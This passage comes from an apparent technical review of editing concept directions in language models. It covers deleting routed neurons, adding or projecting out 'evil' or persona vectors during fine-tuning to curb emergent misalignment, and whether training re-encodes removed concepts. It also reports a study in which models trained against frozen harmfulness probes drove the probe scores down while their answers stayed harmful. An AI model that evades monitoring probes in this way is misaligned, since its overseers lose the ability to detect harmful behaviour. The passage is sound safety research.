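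Removal was less selective in a larger model, where it affected biology more than ordinary text only after further training. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore its biology knowledge by retraining it on two biology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

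### Adding, subtracting and projecting during fine-tuning

Developers can also edit an existing direction while a model trains, instead of choosing where a concept goes. Adding the direction and removing it have nearly opposite effects on what the weights learn. For example, a dataset of bad advice might be easiest to fit when the state has a component of 5 along an "evil" direction c, while the original model's component is 0.

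| Edit while training | Component the weights learn to supply | Component once the edit is off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Add 5c | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2c | 7 | 7 |
| Project out c | None, since it would have no effect | About 0 |

The difference comes from the gradients. Adding a constant passes the gradient back unchanged, so training can still change the weights to produce movement along c, but less of it is needed. Projection also removes the gradient's component along c, so training doesn't push the weights to produce that movement.

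*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposed adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) independently tested this against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér and colleagues took the mean difference between a model's states when it was told to be evil and when it was told to be helpful, and added five times this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

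| Training data | General questions, no defence | General questions, vector added | Questions on the trained topic, no defence | Questions on the trained topic, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Adding the vector nearly eliminated misalignment on general questions, but in three of the four cases it also kept the model from fully learning the narrow behaviour. The vector did not reduce performance on harmless tasks in ordinary fine-tuning, which Kaczér and colleagues describe as consistent with Chen and colleagues' results. Accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 42% to 49%.

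Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Without the vector, training a smaller Qwen model on mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector added once during training, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with five times the vector it fell to 38%. This is likely because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the added vector makes those answers worse.

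*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested projection instead. It learned a small subspace that distinguishes reckless from cautious speakers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then projected it out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the projection did not separate the broad misalignment from the narrow behavior being trained. Projecting the same subspace out only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment.

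The study also removed the subspace from the weight updates but let the model keep using it, and misalignment stayed at 26.6%. Both edits stop the output matrices from learning to write along those directions. The difference in results suggests that the model's use of the directions during training matters more, perhaps because a change elsewhere can make existing weights write along them. The comparison is rough because the two tests trained different sets of weights.

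Subtracting the direction can backfire, as expected from the example. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They too suggest that the training compensated for the subtraction, though they had only one run per condition. In two models of other sizes, projection lowered misalignment.

### Whether training re-encodes a forbidden concept

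Training could make a removed concept reappear in a new form, because any change to the weights that gets useful information past the edit lowers the loss. A fixed network's weights don't adapt to the edit in this way. *LEACE* proposes applying concept scrubbing during training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would get around it by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways.

Whether a network can keep a concept linearly readable despite the edit may depend on whether the edit changes during training. If training projects out a fixed direction (1, 0), the network can move the concept to (0, 1), where a new linear probe can still find it. If the experimenter refits LEACE after every update, the edit removes the concept from (0, 1) as well, and only a nonlinear encoding would remain.

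*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that a model can easily evade a fixed probe. It describes fine-tuning language models to lower the scores that harmfulness probes gave their answers. With the probes frozen, the training penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' internal states had crossed the probes' boundaries without much change in behaviour. Updating the probes after each step reduced harmful answers considerably, but many of the replacements were disrupted text, especially in one of the two models.

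The concept also stayed linearly readable after training against updated probes, even nonlinear ones. New linear probes for harmfulness scored 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before, on a detection measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a third model, new linear probes for dishonesty scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

This is only indirect evidence on the question in *LEACE*. The training penalised harmful states in the model's own answers, but the experimenters fitted and tested the probes on a fixed collection of labelled texts. A model can stop writing harmful answers and still recognise them, so the penalty put little pressure on it to hide the concept. Refitting LEACE throughout training would be a more direct test, because it would block every linear encoding of a concept that the task rewards.

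The persona experiment tested a stronger restriction, and the model did not learn to bypass it during training. But this was one short fine-tune of one model, and the model might have learned to bypass the restriction with longer training.

A concept can also seem to return when an edit is incomplete. After ordinary fine-tuning, the persona study projected the subspace out of output matrices, then learned the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what it found lay inside the subspace it had projected out, so the edit probably missed some of the weights that write to the residual stream.

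### Monitoring the concept afterwards

A named coordinate is easy to monitor because anyone can read its value without training a probe. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring such a region to detect when a model uses a capability. The value is unambiguous only if no other concept uses the coordinate. In the colour models without repulsion, for example, a large positive value meant red and a large negative value meant cyan.

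The monitor can also miss a second copy of the concept on other coordinates. Cloud and colleagues checked for this in an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of a 32-coordinate state and 5 to 9 to the other half, then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. The new decoder could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a stricter test than a linear probe because the decoder was nonlinear.

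Editing a model along a learned concept direction c makes the results of later inspection harder to interpret. While a projection is active, the component along c is always zero, so it is useless for monitoring. Adding c during training doesn't remove this component, and a probe along c may still work once the addition stops, though fine-tuning could have shifted the model's states. After a model is trained against a frozen probe, a low score from that probe is no evidence of safety, so an inspector has to train a new one.
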